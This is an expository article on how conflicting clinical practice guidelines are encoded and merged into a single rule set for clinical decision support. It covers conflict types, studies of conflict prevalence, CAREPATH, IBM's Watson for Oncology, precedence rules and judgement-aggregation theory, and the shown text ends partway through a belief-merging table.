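# Merging conflicting clinical guidelines into one specification for an AI decision system

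## Clinical guidelines, executable rules and the ways they conflict

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations published by an expert body for the care of a condition. Medical societies and government agencies issue guidelines for most common diseases, usually after a panel has reviewed the research and debated how doctors should apply it. Each recommendation is an instruction to do or avoid something for a particular group of patients. Panels usually rate the strength of each recommendation to show clinicians how firmly they support it.

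Since the 1990s, medical informatics researchers have been translating guidelines into rules that a computer can execute, a process called encoding. An encoded guideline is called a computer-interpretable guideline, and the software that applies it to a patient's record and advises the clinician is a decision support system. Encoding a single guideline is mostly careful translation, but there are usually several, and researchers must also resolve the conflicts between them. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* reports that the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a US catalogue, listed 486 guidelines for hypertension alone in November 2015. A patient with hypertension may well have other diseases, each with its own guidelines.

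A decision system that has to follow several guidelines or comparable sources needs a merged specification, which is a single set of rules, priorities and exceptions that determines what the system does where the sources conflict. If developers skip the merge, the conflicts remain. Developers now often connect a language model to a library of guidelines and let it answer from whatever passages it retrieves. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, point out that contradictory passages then reach the model side by side and can mislead it.

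### From recommendation to rule

Many panels grade their recommendations with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty ranges from high to very low, and a recommendation is either strong or conditional ("weak" in older documents). A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, or the reverse, for nearly all the patients concerned. It makes a conditional one when the balance is close or uncertain, or when the right choice depends on what the patient values. Most informed patients would still choose the action under a conditional recommendation, but many would not, so the clinician has to discuss the choice with the patient.

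A decision system can encode a strong recommendation as a default action, but a conditional one can at best become a prompt for a conversation. Two conditional recommendations that point in opposite directions may both be defensible. Societies also don't always grade their recommendations. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* covers 7,582 recommendations that 23 US medical societies issued from 2019 to 2023. The societies rated 30% of them strong, 18% moderate and 27% weak, and gave the remaining 25% no strength. Only 10% rested on evidence that the societies rated as strong. "Moderate" is not a GRADE strength, so the scales also differ between societies.

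A recommendation about statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, shows what encoding involves. Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, reviewed guidelines on preventing heart attacks, strokes and related disease in people who have not yet had any. In two of the guidelines the panels advise clinicians to offer atorvastatin 20 mg to high-risk patients, including those with diabetes, after a risk assessment and an informed discussion. As a rule it might look like this:

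```
IF        no diagnosed atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease
AND       risk on [named calculator] is at or above [threshold]
AND       clinician and patient have discussed the treatment
THEN      offer atorvastatin 20 mg daily
STRENGTH  strong
```

Xie and Du write this kind of rule as C ⇒ A. The condition C combines yes-or-no facts about the patient, such as having diabetes, and numerical ones, such as kidney function below a certain value. The action A attaches a permission, such as "recommend" or "contraindicate", to a drug or strategy.

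The two square brackets cause trouble because "high-risk" has to be turned into a number, and the guidelines that Bredehorst and colleagues reviewed differ on both which risk calculator to use and what level of risk calls for treatment. Two people could each encode the wording faithfully and still select different patients. The rule also leaves out an exception. Elsewhere in one of the two guidelines, the panel advises patients who take medicines that interact with cytochrome P450, a family of liver enzymes that break down many drugs, to take pravastatin or rosuvastatin instead of atorvastatin. A reader who knows the whole document applies that exception automatically, but a computer will offer these patients atorvastatin until someone adds the exception to the rule.

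### The encoding languages

Researchers have designed several languages for this purpose. Arden Syntax, an early one, stores each medical decision as a separate Medical Logic Module, which holds the context in which the rule matters, the conditions that trigger it and the action that follows. GLIF, PROforma, Asbru and EON describe what *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* calls task-network models, which are sets of decisions and actions that a care team carries out in sequence or in parallel over time. An Asbru plan, for instance, has conditions for starting, suspending, restarting and aborting it. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* explains that the plan can also record the intention behind the treatment, such as a diastolic blood pressure below 85. Current work relies on two standards from HL7, an organisation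 that sets formats for health data. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) fixes how systems represent and exchange items such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result. Clinical Quality Language expresses the logic over those items, in one form for people to read and another for machines to run. US quality-measurement programmes have adopted it widely, though Xie and Du describe translating clinical prose into it as a labour-intensive bottleneck.

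*Comparing computer-interpretable guideline models* (Peleg, Tu and colleagues, 2003) is the main side-by-side test of the older languages. It covered six of them: Asbru, EON, GLIF, PROforma, GUIDE and PRODIGY. The group behind each language used it to encode parts of the same two guidelines, one on chronic cough and one on high blood pressure. The researchers then compared the results on eight components, listed on *CIG Comparison*, an OpenClinical page that archives the encodings. Four components concern the guideline itself (plan organisation, goals, actions and decision-making models), and the other four connect it to patient data (the expression language, data interpretation, medical concepts and the patient record model).

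The languages organised plans and wrote conditions in similar ways, and made similar assumptions about the medical record. They differed most in how they modelled decisions, represented goals and structured medical actions, and in whether they used scenarios. These differences make guidelines harder to merge, because when two treatment plans conflict, the software needs information about what each action was for and how the alternatives compare, and the six groups had not settled how to represent either. The comparison covered how the languages represent guidelines but not how the encodings run, so it doesn't show whether the six versions of the blood-pressure guideline would have produced the same advice for the same patient.

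Hospitals rarely adopted these languages. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* attributes much of this to the gap between how the languages describe a patient and how electronic records store patient data, and some of it to the proliferation of guidelines.

### Kinds of conflict

When two recommendations are written as C ⇒ A, the kind of conflict between them depends on how their conditions relate. Xie and Du logically define three kinds, which they call intrinsic, implication and local conflict, or more plainly, direct, subset and overlap conflict.

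In a direct conflict, two rules cover exactly the same patients but give opposing instructions. Zadrozny, Hematialam and Garbayo (2017), in *Towards Semantic Modeling of Contradictions and Disagreements*, took an example from a table of then-current US breast cancer screening guidelines. For women aged 50 to 74 at average risk, one body recommended a mammogram every year and another recommended one every two years. The present split between US vaccine schedules also includes direct conflicts.

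Two such rules can differ without contradicting each other, and Zadrozny and colleagues give an exact test for telling the two cases apart. If one body recommends at least 150 minutes of exercise a week and another recommends 150 to 300, someone who exercises for 30 minutes on six days satisfies both. The test treats the possible values of a parameter (a dose, a duration, an interval) as a lattice, a structure in which any two values a₁ and a₂ have a "meet", written a₁ ∧ a₂. The meet is the loosest value that satisfies both. For "20 minutes or more" and "30 minutes or more", it is "30 minutes or more". No value satisfies both "yearly" and "every two years", so their meet is the bottom element ⊥. Two recommendations contradict each other if a₁ ∧ a₂ = ⊥. They merely disagree if the meet is not ⊥ but differs from at least one of the original values.

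This is useful for merging because the meet is a candidate solution to a mere disagreement. But adopting it requires care. If one panel recommended 100 to 200 minutes and another 150 to 300, the meet would be 150 to 200, a range that neither panel considered on its merits.

In a subset conflict, the rule for a narrower group contradicts the rule for a wider group that contains it. For example, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended yearly mammograms for women over 40, but the US Preventive Services Task Force told clinicians to decide case by case for women aged 40 to 49, based on each woman's risk and preferences. A system that follows the College would book a 45-year-old for a mammogram every year without the case-by-case decision that the Task Force recommended.

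Subset conflicts are hard to interpret because many of them are intended. Two of the guidelines in the Bredehorst review recommend statins for patients with chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or worse, unless there is a contraindication such as dialysis. Within one document, this reads as a rule with an exception, not a conflict. If one body had issued the broad rule and another the narrow one, the encoder would have to guess whether the second panel intended an exception or disagreed with the first.

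An overlap conflict arises when neither patient group contains the other but some patients belong to both. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, found one between guidelines for osteoporosis and diabetes. Patients with osteoporosis should do weight-bearing exercise, but some diabetic patients with advanced peripheral neuropathy, a form of nerve damage, should avoid it. Each guideline makes sense by itself, so a specialist who reads only one has no reason to suspect a conflict. Overlap conflicts can multiply quickly because any two diseases that can occur together may produce one. They made up more than nine in ten of the conflicts in the 12 Chinese guidelines that Xie and Du encoded.

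Conflicts also arise between versions of a single guideline. *Shifting Thresholds* compares which US adults qualify for blood-pressure drugs under the 2017 and 2025 editions of the same American guideline. Between 61% and 63% qualify under neither edition, and 36% qualify under both. Fewer than 0.2% lose eligibility under the 2025 edition, and 1.4% gain it with the full version of that edition's risk calculator. These changes affect small shares of all US adults, but a system that still uses the old edition will give the outdated answer to everyone affected.

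The logical scheme misses an important kind of conflict. A clinician following two rules for different diseases may prescribe drugs that are dangerous together. Neither rule prohibits anything, so comparing the rules won't reveal the conflict. The software also needs a drug interaction reference, which in effect serves as another set of rules.

Guidelines can conflict even when no panel has made a mistake. *When probiotics guidelines differ* attributes the differences between expert bodies to interpretation, value judgements and how much uncertainty each panel accepts when making a recommendation. These factors matter most when the measured effects are small and the trial results are inconsistent. Two careful panels can review the same studies and reach directly conflicting recommendations that further reading of the evidence will not reconcile.

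### How common conflict is

Multimorbidity, when one patient has two or more long-term conditions, is widespread. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* (Fraccaro, Arguello Casteleiro and colleagues, 2015) cites population studies that put it at 23.2% of people in Scotland and 29.7% in the Netherlands, where it reaches 78% among those over 80. Clinical research tends to concentrate on one disease at a time, and so do the guidelines based on it.

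Boyd and colleagues applied clinical guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, hypertension and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of moderate severity. They combined every relevant recommendation into one treatment plan. To keep it simple and cheap, they chose generic drugs with the fewest daily doses and used one drug for two conditions where they could. The plan still required 12 medications in 19 doses a day, taken at five different times, plus 14 non-drug activities. The drugs would have cost her $406 a month.

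Some of the treatments also worked against each other. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives two examples from her case. Anti-inflammatory drugs for osteoarthritis can raise blood pressure, and hydrochlorothiazide for hypertension can raise blood glucose. But much of what is wrong with the plan is the combined burden of rules that don't contradict each other, such as those for different morning tablets. A program that looked only for contradictions would miss most of this burden. Boyd's study shows what one person would have to do to follow five guidelines fully, but it doesn't report how often guidelines conflict, and the researchers chose the patient. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, object that studies of single, carefully constructed patients are likely to overstate the problem.

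For their own systematic count, a general practitioner and two pharmacists went through 12 guidelines that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published from 2006 to 2011, and listed every drug that the guidelines recommend starting as long-term treatment. For three of the guidelines, they looked up each drug in the *British National Formulary*, the reference that most UK clinicians use, and noted potentially serious interactions with the conditions covered by the other guidelines and with the drugs recommended for those conditions.

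| Guideline | Drug–drug interactions | Drug–disease interactions | Drug–disease interactions involving chronic kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 133 | 32 | 27 |
| Depression | 89 | 6 | 6 |
| Heart failure | 111 | 10 | 10 |

The guidelines warned about very few of these. The diabetes guideline mentioned two of its 133 drug–drug interactions, the depression guideline mentioned only the bleeding risk when patients combine certain antidepressants with aspirin or anti-inflammatory drugs, and the heart failure guideline discussed none. Because the drug–disease interactions are concentrated in kidney disease, a merged specification could handle most of them with a modest set of rules about kidney function. The drug–drug interactions can't be reduced in the same way, and Dumbreck and colleagues concluded that there are too many pairs for any paper guideline to list.

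However, the figures count possible pairs of drugs, not patients harmed. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is, and the label includes combinations that a doctor may prescribe with caution and monitoring. For depression and heart failure, only about a fifth of the pairs involved a first-line drug, one meant for nearly everyone with the disease. The rest involved second-line drugs that many patients are never prescribed. NICE has since revised its advice, so the exact numbers apply only to the earlier guidelines.

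*Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* reports a newer and much broader count, pairing each condition that has a guideline with each condition that might accompany it. The recommendations dealt with 379 of the 4,256 pairings, or 9%. Coverage was higher for closely related conditions (30%) than for other pairs (7%). For most combinations, then, the encoder will find nothing in the guideline about which instruction should give way, although a missing pairing is not in itself a conflict and many pairs probably need no special advice.

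These studies all concern patients with several diseases, but Bredehorst and colleagues asked whether guidelines agree when they address the same subject. They extracted 581 recommendations from 26 guidelines and sorted the comparable ones into 124 clusters, one for each clinical question. The recommendations were consistent in 44 clusters (35%), but only four of those were both highly consistent and backed by a large body of good evidence. The other 80 clusters were inconsistent. One of the sharpest disagreements was over screening for cardiovascular risk. One panel recommended a systematic programme, another recommended that doctors check patients as the occasion arose, and a third advised against systematic screening.

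The share of cardiovascular advice that gives opposed instructions must be well below two-thirds. The researchers rated 57 of the 80 inconsistent clusters as only mildly inconsistent and 11 as highly so. They compared scope, strength and evidence grade as well as content, so two panels could recommend the same action and still count as inconsistent. Another 136 topics appeared in only one guideline, so the researchers had nothing to compare them with.

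The rate of conflict also seems to vary by medical field. *The Systematic Guideline Review*, an earlier application of the same general method to chronic heart failure, found 25 of 35 recommendations consistent and nine inconsistent. Some of the gap between this result and that of Bredehorst's team may come from the scale, since Bredehorst's team added a category for mild inconsistency. *Inconsistent medication recommendations for immune-mediated inflammatory diseases* compares guidelines on which drugs are safe in pregnancy. The guidelines agreed on 92.1% of comparisons in gastroenterology, 78.0% in dermatology and 68.9% in rheumatology. When one guideline calls a drug safe for a pregnant patient and another calls it unsafe, the conflict is about as direct as it can be, so the rheumatology figure is more worrying than a lower rate of agreement caused by differences in emphasis.

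Any such percentage also depends on first finding recommendations that concern the same patients, which is hard. *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared a Dutch guideline with a US one. Of 72 patient characteristics, 10 matched exactly, 16 were related and 46 had no counterpart. Only 11 patient groups had identical definitions in both guidelines. The advice for them was identical in two cases, related in five and substantially different in four. One of the related pairs was "consider chemotherapy" and "systemic therapy", and whether these conflict depends on how the encoder chooses to represent them.

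## Choosing the sources and deciding which prevails

Nobody can encode all 486 hypertension guidelines, so a merge starts with deciding which guidelines to include and which one prevails when two disagree. No agreed method exists for either decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Framework for Multimorbidity*, looked for a common standard for using guidelines in multimorbidity and found only a handful of frameworks, most at least five years old and many limited to particular diseases. They are now building a standard by expert consensus. Their first draft was a decision graph with 12 nodes, and they planned to finish in June 2026.

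In their preparatory work, they also found 82 guidelines and consensus statements with drug recommendations for patients who have some combination of diabetes, coronary heart disease and stroke. Guidelines written for combinations of diseases are a good place to start, because a team that collects one guideline per disease may spend months settling conflicts that another panel has already settled.

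### Appraising the candidates

Most teams filter the candidates with AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation), a checklist that an international group of guideline developers and researchers published in 2009. *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* describes it as the most widely used of some 40 such tools. Reviewers score 23 items from 1 to 7. The items fall into six domains, which cover the guideline's scope, who took part in writing it, the rigour of the panel's methods, the clarity of the text, the help it gives with putting the advice into practice, and the panel's editorial independence. Each domain gets its own percentage:

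```
score = (points given - lowest possible) / (highest possible - lowest possible)
```

The rigour domain has eight items, so two reviewers can give a guideline between 16 and 112 points in total. If they give it 64, it scores (64 − 16) / (112 − 16), or 50%.

*Treatment Guidelines for PTSD* notes that nobody has established a cut-off for a good guideline, so it is up to the team whether 50% is good enough. The score also describes how the panel worked, not whether its advice is right. *Clinical practice guidelines for the care of people experiencing chronic primary pain* warns that AGREE II doesn't assess how credible the recommendations are or how easily clinicians could implement them. A companion tool, AGREE-REX, rates the recommendations. All 322 participants in *Development and Validation of a Tool to Assess the Quality* found it usable, but that doesn't show that it identifies better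 advice.

*Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community* shows how far AGREE II domain scores can diverge. Across 45 sets of scores for guidelines on five diseases, the median was 83% for clarity, 14% for rigour and 0% for editorial independence. An encoder could easily translate such clear text into rules without learning how well founded the rules were. The low rigour scores may be partly unfair, since AGREE II rewards panels for reporting their methods and a careful panel may not have written them down. For the same reason, AGREE II is better for screening out guidelines than for ranking them. If a team used the scores to settle conflicts, an incorrect recommendation from a guideline with well-reported methods would prevail over a correct one from a guideline with poorly reported methods.

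### Adapting a guideline from elsewhere

Even an excellent guideline may not suit the hospital that wants to use it. *Development, Evaluation, and impLemenTation for guideline adaptation* describes the two main methods for handling this. In ADAPTE, a local panel follows 24 steps in three phases (set-up, adaptation and finalisation). GRADE-ADOLOPMENT has eight steps, and its name combines adoption, adaptation and development, the panel's three options for each recommendation.

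The panel works from the Evidence-to-Decision table, in which the original authors recorded their judgements about benefits, harms, costs, feasibility and so on. The *European Network for Optimization of Veterinary Antimicrobial Therapy (ENOVAT) guidelines*, from veterinary medicine, give the clearest short account of the next step. The local panel asks whether each judgement still holds where it works. If they all hold, it adopts the recommendation. If some don't, it changes the recommendation and records why. If no suitable source exists, it writes a new recommendation. *Recommendations for the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis in Saudi Arabia* describes how Saudi rheumatologists applied this process to a US arthritis guideline.

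*Contextual differences considered in the Tunisian ADOLOPMENT of the European guidelines*, on breast cancer screening, adds that local panels are more likely to revise judgements about context than judgements about health effects. Encoders can therefore keep claims about what a treatment does separate from judgements about cost and availability, so that two hospitals can share the claims and set their own values for the judgements. But adaptation moves guidance on only one topic to a new place, so a patient with four diseases still falls under four adapted guidelines.

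### Harmonising by consensus

The Canadian Cardiovascular Harmonized National Guideline Endeavour (C-CHANGE) began in 2008 because clinicians complained that they had too many guidelines to follow and that some seemed contradictory. Its panel picks recommendations from the country's cardiovascular guidelines and publishes them as a single set for primary care.

For the 2022 edition, the panel started with more than 200 recommendations from 11 guideline groups. Each member had one vote, and most members were primary care practitioners. To pass the first round, a recommendation from the previous edition needed 70% support and a new one needed a score of at least 7 out of 10. In the second round, each needed 80% support, which left 83 recommendations.

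C-CHANGE kept the original wording and grade of every recommendation it selected. This respects the groups that wrote the recommendations, but it also means that the panel can leave out one of two conflicting recommendations and can't write a third that reconciles them.

The programme's latest guideline, *Management of brain–heart multimorbidity* (2026), involved more new writing. According to *Consensus methodology for the Canadian brain and heart clinical practice guidelines* (2026), a review team set the evidence level and strength of each recommendation, and all the expert subgroups had to ratify the results before the steering committee approved them. The French edition, *Prise en charge de la multimorbidité cœur–cerveau*, explains that the panel tried to make each recommendation specific, measurable and easy to build into electronic records, so some of the encoder's work is already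 done.

### CAREPATH: one guideline before any code

CAREPATH is an EU-funded project for older people with several diseases along with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Its clinicians took consensus further by merging all their sources into one prose guideline before the engineers encoded anything.

Robbins, Muthalagappan and colleagues set out a procedure for choosing sources in *Protocol for Creating a Single, Holistic and Digitally Implementable Consensus Clinical Guideline*. Reviewers search guideline databases and the websites of specialist societies, then cut the results to roughly five to ten guidelines per condition. Two reviewers score these independently with AGREE II and drop those with low scores. In the project itself, the team assessed 52 guidelines and kept 25.

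The clinicians then settle the conflicts through a modified Delphi process, with repeated rounds of questionnaires and votes and a day-long meeting in the middle. Participants first review statements from individual guidelines, then receive statements in pairs. At the meeting, they discuss the areas of conflict and vote on each. Engineers also take part so they can object to any sentence that software couldn't carry out. Afterwards, the clinicians keep voting on each section until they agree, and outside experts review the draft.

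*Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* (2024) reports the result: 296 rules, which the engineers built into 65 software services. The services show their advice to clinicians on cards. (The abstract counts 346 cards and the results section 326, a slightly awkward discrepancy in a paper about traceability.)

This order of work spared the engineers from settling medical disagreements on their own and let the clinicians read what they were approving. But Robbins and colleagues found the process time-consuming and saw no feasible way to automate the reconciliation. Merging the text also makes it harder to trace a recommendation to its source. Each card cites a chapter and page of the consensus guideline, so a doctor who wants to know which of the 25 sources prevailed has to look elsewhere. If one of those sources changes, the clinicians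 have to find and reconsider every passage that drew on it.

The team also did not automate the choice of drugs, partly because a doctor may face too many options once side effects are considered. Although 117 of the 296 rules concern drug treatment, the software presents the guidance as text, and the clinician edits the medication list by hand. CAREPATH therefore shows that a group can agree on one text from 25 guidelines, but doctors using its software must still make some of the hardest choices themselves.

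### Watson for Oncology: one hospital's preferences

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which went on sale in the mid-2010s, took nearly the opposite approach. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". An investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that this advice came from a couple of dozen physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Staff at some of the hospitals that bought the software believed the advice drew on practice around the world. The software also displayed relevant studies, but these didn't determine the recommendation.

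According to internal documents that STAT quoted in a later article, copied in the AI Incident Database, one or two doctors trained the software for each type of cancer. They worked from invented cases, so they were in effect entering their own preferences. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it by arguing that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial. His argument has some merit, because the doctors sometimes had to choose a treatment with little evidence to go on. In a bladder cancer training session that STAT's reporters watched, they had to do so for patients in whom six rounds of chemotherapy had failed.

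Doctors at other hospitals compared Watson's answers with their own. At a hospital in Copenhagen, they agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the project. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer in South Korea. For 41.5% of them, the hospital's team chose a treatment that Watson recommended. The figure rises to 87.7% if treatments Watson labeled "for consideration" also count.

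Most of the 38 mismatches at the stricter level reflected differences between Korean and American treatment habits. In 19 cases, the Korean team gave patients S-1 after surgery, where Watson recommended chemoradiation or other drugs. S-1 is a chemotherapy drug used routinely in Korea but not in the United States. In another 11, the team and Watson chose different drugs for HER2-positive metastatic cancer. Three patients turned down a drug that the national insurance didn't cover, three wanted to join a clinical trial, and Watson's recommendations didn't account for the medical history of the other two.

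*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies from China, India and Korea. In the seven studies with complete data, covering 1,738 patients, local teams chose a "recommended" treatment for 55% of patients and a "for consideration" one for 29%. Watson usually listed the treatment that the local doctors wanted, but often not at the top. Its sources had supplied a reasonable set of options along with one hospital's ranking of them, which doctors elsewhere often didn't share. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* attributes disagreements in Thailand largely to regional guidelines, and those in one Chinese study mainly to what patients could afford.

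These percentages measure agreement with local doctors, which isn't the same as good treatment, so they don't show who was right. The New York and Korean teams may each have been right about their own patients. Fortune (2018) relayed a more direct accusation from STAT, which reported on internal documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. No patients were harmed, and IBM rejected the account as inaccurate and out of date.

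IBM let hospitals customise the system. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, where oncologists follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, added its own treatments, but its doctors then saw little point in getting back recommendations they had just entered. At a related hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's advice almost every time. The patients there may well have received better care than before, but the New York preferences had the most influence on these doctors, who, without specialist training, were the least able to notice a bad fit.

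### Five precedence rules

IBM in effect used a precedence rule, a rule fixed in advance for deciding which of two conflicting recommendations prevails. Under IBM's rule, Memorial Sloan Kettering always prevailed. Five general precedence rules come up often, and lawyers have used the first three for centuries to settle conflicts between statutes.

One way to settle a conflict is to follow the guideline from the higher authority, such as the ministry or regulator a hospital answers to. This makes it clear who is responsible, and the result will be consistent wherever that guideline is consistent and covers the question. But authority in one place may count for little in another. Korean researchers reported that their national insurance system didn't pay for the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. The rule also doesn't help when people dispute who the authority is, as they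 now do over US vaccine schedules.

One reason to **prefer newer guidelines over older ones** is that medicine changes and old rules can do harm. Canadian panels used to recommend aspirin to prevent first heart attacks in people over 50 with hypertension, but have since withdrawn the advice. However, a guideline's date is a poor guide to the age of a particular rule. Of the 83 recommendations in the 2022 C-CHANGE edition, 35 were neither new nor revised. A newer guideline may also be contested. *Official Scientific Statement from the Brazilian Society of Cardiovascular Surgery* (Hossne, Dallan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a 2021 US guideline on blocked coronary arteries replaced several from 2011 and 2015. The new panel downgraded bypass surgery for many patients with stable disease in three arteries, and the two main US societies of chest surgeons refused to endorse the guideline.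 A system that always prefers the newer document would have followed the new panel without anyone deciding that it should.

One way to settle a conflict is to let the **specific rule prevail over the general one**. A narrow rule is often an intended exception, and the panel that wrote it presumably thought harder about those patients. But specificity depends on how finely a panel divided up its patients, which has nothing to do with whether its advice was right. In the mammogram conflict, the Task Force's advice to decide case by case would prevail over the College's yearly mammogram for a 45-year-old woman, only because the Task Force wrote a separate rule for women in their forties. If the College had repeated its advice in a separate rule for women aged 44 to 46, the College's advice would prevail.

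The specificity rule often gives no answer. In 2021 KDIGO, an international kidney group, set a systolic blood pressure target below 120 for people with chronic kidney disease, with or without diabetes. The Canadian target for people with diabetes, with or without kidney disease, was below 130. Both targets apply to a patient with both conditions, and neither is more specific, because neither patient population contains the other. Most of the conflicts Xie and Du found were overlaps of this kind, so the specificity rule would have settled very few.

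Letting the recommendation with stronger evidence prevail comes closest to what a patient would want, and GRADE and similar systems exist to make this possible. However, some essential treatments have never had good trials. Loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid in heart failure, rest on low-quality evidence, and the C-CHANGE panel had to make an exception to its evidence requirement to keep them. Under a strict evidence rule, almost any trial-backed recommendation that conflicted with a loop diuretic would prevail, even for a patient struggling to breathe. The rule also can't settle conflicts between panels that interpret the same trials differently. An abstract in *SCTS annual meeting 2023 abstracts* describes this problem among coronary guidelines.

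**Prohibition over permission.** If one rule says to give a drug and another says to avoid it, withholding it at least gives the doctor time to think. Security engineers apply the same principle to computer access, where a single "deny" usually overrides any number of "allows". But leaving a patient untreated can also be fatal. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause strokes, and the anticoagulant warfarin prevents about 60% of them compared with a placebo. Suppose a guideline on falls tells doctors to avoid anticoagulants in patients who fall often. If prohibitions always take priority, some of those patients who also have atrial fibrillation will have strokes that warfarin would have prevented. Prohibitions also accumulate as a team adds guidelines. If the team turned every drug–drug interaction that Dumbreck and colleagues found for the diabetes guideline into a ban, it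 would rule out many combinations that doctors prescribe with monitoring.

These rules also conflict with each other:

| Two conflicting recommendations | One precedence rule | Another precedence rule |
|---|---|---|
| A leading US centre: chemoradiation after stomach cancer surgery. A Korean team, for Korean patients: S-1 alone | Higher authority: chemoradiation | Specific over general: S-1 |
| New: atorvastatin for high-risk patients. Old: pravastatin or rosuvastatin for those taking certain interacting medicines | Newer over older: atorvastatin | Specific over general: pravastatin or rosuvastatin |
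| Backed by a large trial: systolic pressure below 120 for high-risk patients over 75. Backed by consensus: 130 to 140 for older patients with dementia | Stronger evidence: below 120 | Specific over general: 130 to 140 |
| Backed by trials: metformin for type 2 diabetes. Backed by observational data: no metformin in severe kidney disease | Stronger evidence: metformin | Prohibition over permission: no metformin |
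| Old: no beta-blockers in heart failure. New: beta-blockers in heart failure | Newer over older: beta-blockers | Prohibition over permission: no beta-blockers |

The dates in the second row are hypothetical, but the last row describes a real change. Doctors long regarded beta-blockers as dangerous in heart failure, and the drugs are now one of its four standard treatments. A system that kept the old prohibition and gave prohibitions priority over conflicting recommendations would still withhold them.

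A team that adopts all five rules therefore has to rank them too, and there are 120 possible orders. Lawyers have long had a maxim for the case in the second row, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. No such convention exists for the other rows. In any order, a precedence rule can only select one of the conflicting recommendations, whereas mitigation aims to find a third drug that satisfies both panels.

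### Why voting among the sources can fail

If no source deserves to rank above the rest, a majority vote seems fair. Suppose three panels each decide whether a patient is at high risk and whether doctors should treat all high-risk patients. High risk is the only reason for treatment under discussion, so a panel will recommend treating this patient if and only if it answers yes to both questions.

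| | This patient is high risk | Treat all high-risk patients | Treat this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | yes | yes | yes |
| Panel B | yes | no | no |
| Panel C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each panel is consistent, the majority positions contradict each other. Most panels hold that the patient is high risk, and most hold that doctors should treat all high-risk patients, yet most decline to treat this one. This is plausible, since the panels behind the statin guidelines disagreed about both who is high risk and whether doctors should treat all high-risk patients.

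Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that a cleverer way of counting votes won't fix this. Their theorem covers any group of two or more voters who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negations of all these. They ask for a method of combining the judgements that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgements.
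- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter holds which view.
- Systematicity: the result for each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no such method always produces a collective view that is complete (it includes each proposition or its negation), consistent and deductively closed (it includes everything that follows from the propositions in it).

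The three panels show why. Two of them accept "this patient is high risk", two accept "treat all high-risk patients", and two accept "do not treat this patient". Anonymity means that only the number of votes matters, and systematicity means that two votes must have the same effect each time. So the method has to accept all three statements or none. All three together are contradictory. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept their opposites: the patient isn't high risk, doctors shouldn't treat all high-risk patients, and they should treat this one. Those statements are contradictory too, because high risk was the only reason to treat.

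Any solution must give up one of the conditions. Ranking the sources by authority gives up anonymity, because the top source always prevails. A team can give up systematicity by voting only on the first two columns and deducing the third, and then the patient gets treatment. Voting only on the last column also sounds reasonable, but then the patient doesn't get treatment.

Completeness is perhaps the easiest requirement to give up. The team accepts only what a large majority supports and leaves the rest open. Any threshold above two-thirds prevents the team from accepting three statements that can't all be true. If more than two-thirds of the voters accepted each statement, at least one voter would have to accept all three, which a consistent voter can't do. With only three sources, all three must agree. C-CHANGE requires 80% in its second round, which is above two-thirds, though its members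 vote on which recommendations to include and not on chains of reasoning.

### Merging whole positions

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, two logicians working in computer science, developed a different approach in *Merging Information Under Constraints* (2002). In belief merging, each source is a set of logical statements, and the merged result must satisfy a separate constraint. The paper lists nine conditions for a reasonable merge. One is that the result must be consistent whenever the constraint is. Another is that if the sources are compatible with each other and with the constraint, the merge combines them. A third is that a merge of two sources may not just favor one over the other.

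A common way to meet these conditions is to look for the possible outcome that is closest to all the sources together. The distance between an outcome and a source is the number of facts on which they differ. For the three panels, the constraint is that doctors treat this patient exactly when the patient is high risk and they treat all high-risk patients. Four outcomes satisfy it:

| High risk? | Treat all high-risk? | Treat this patient? | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Total |
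|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no | no | no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

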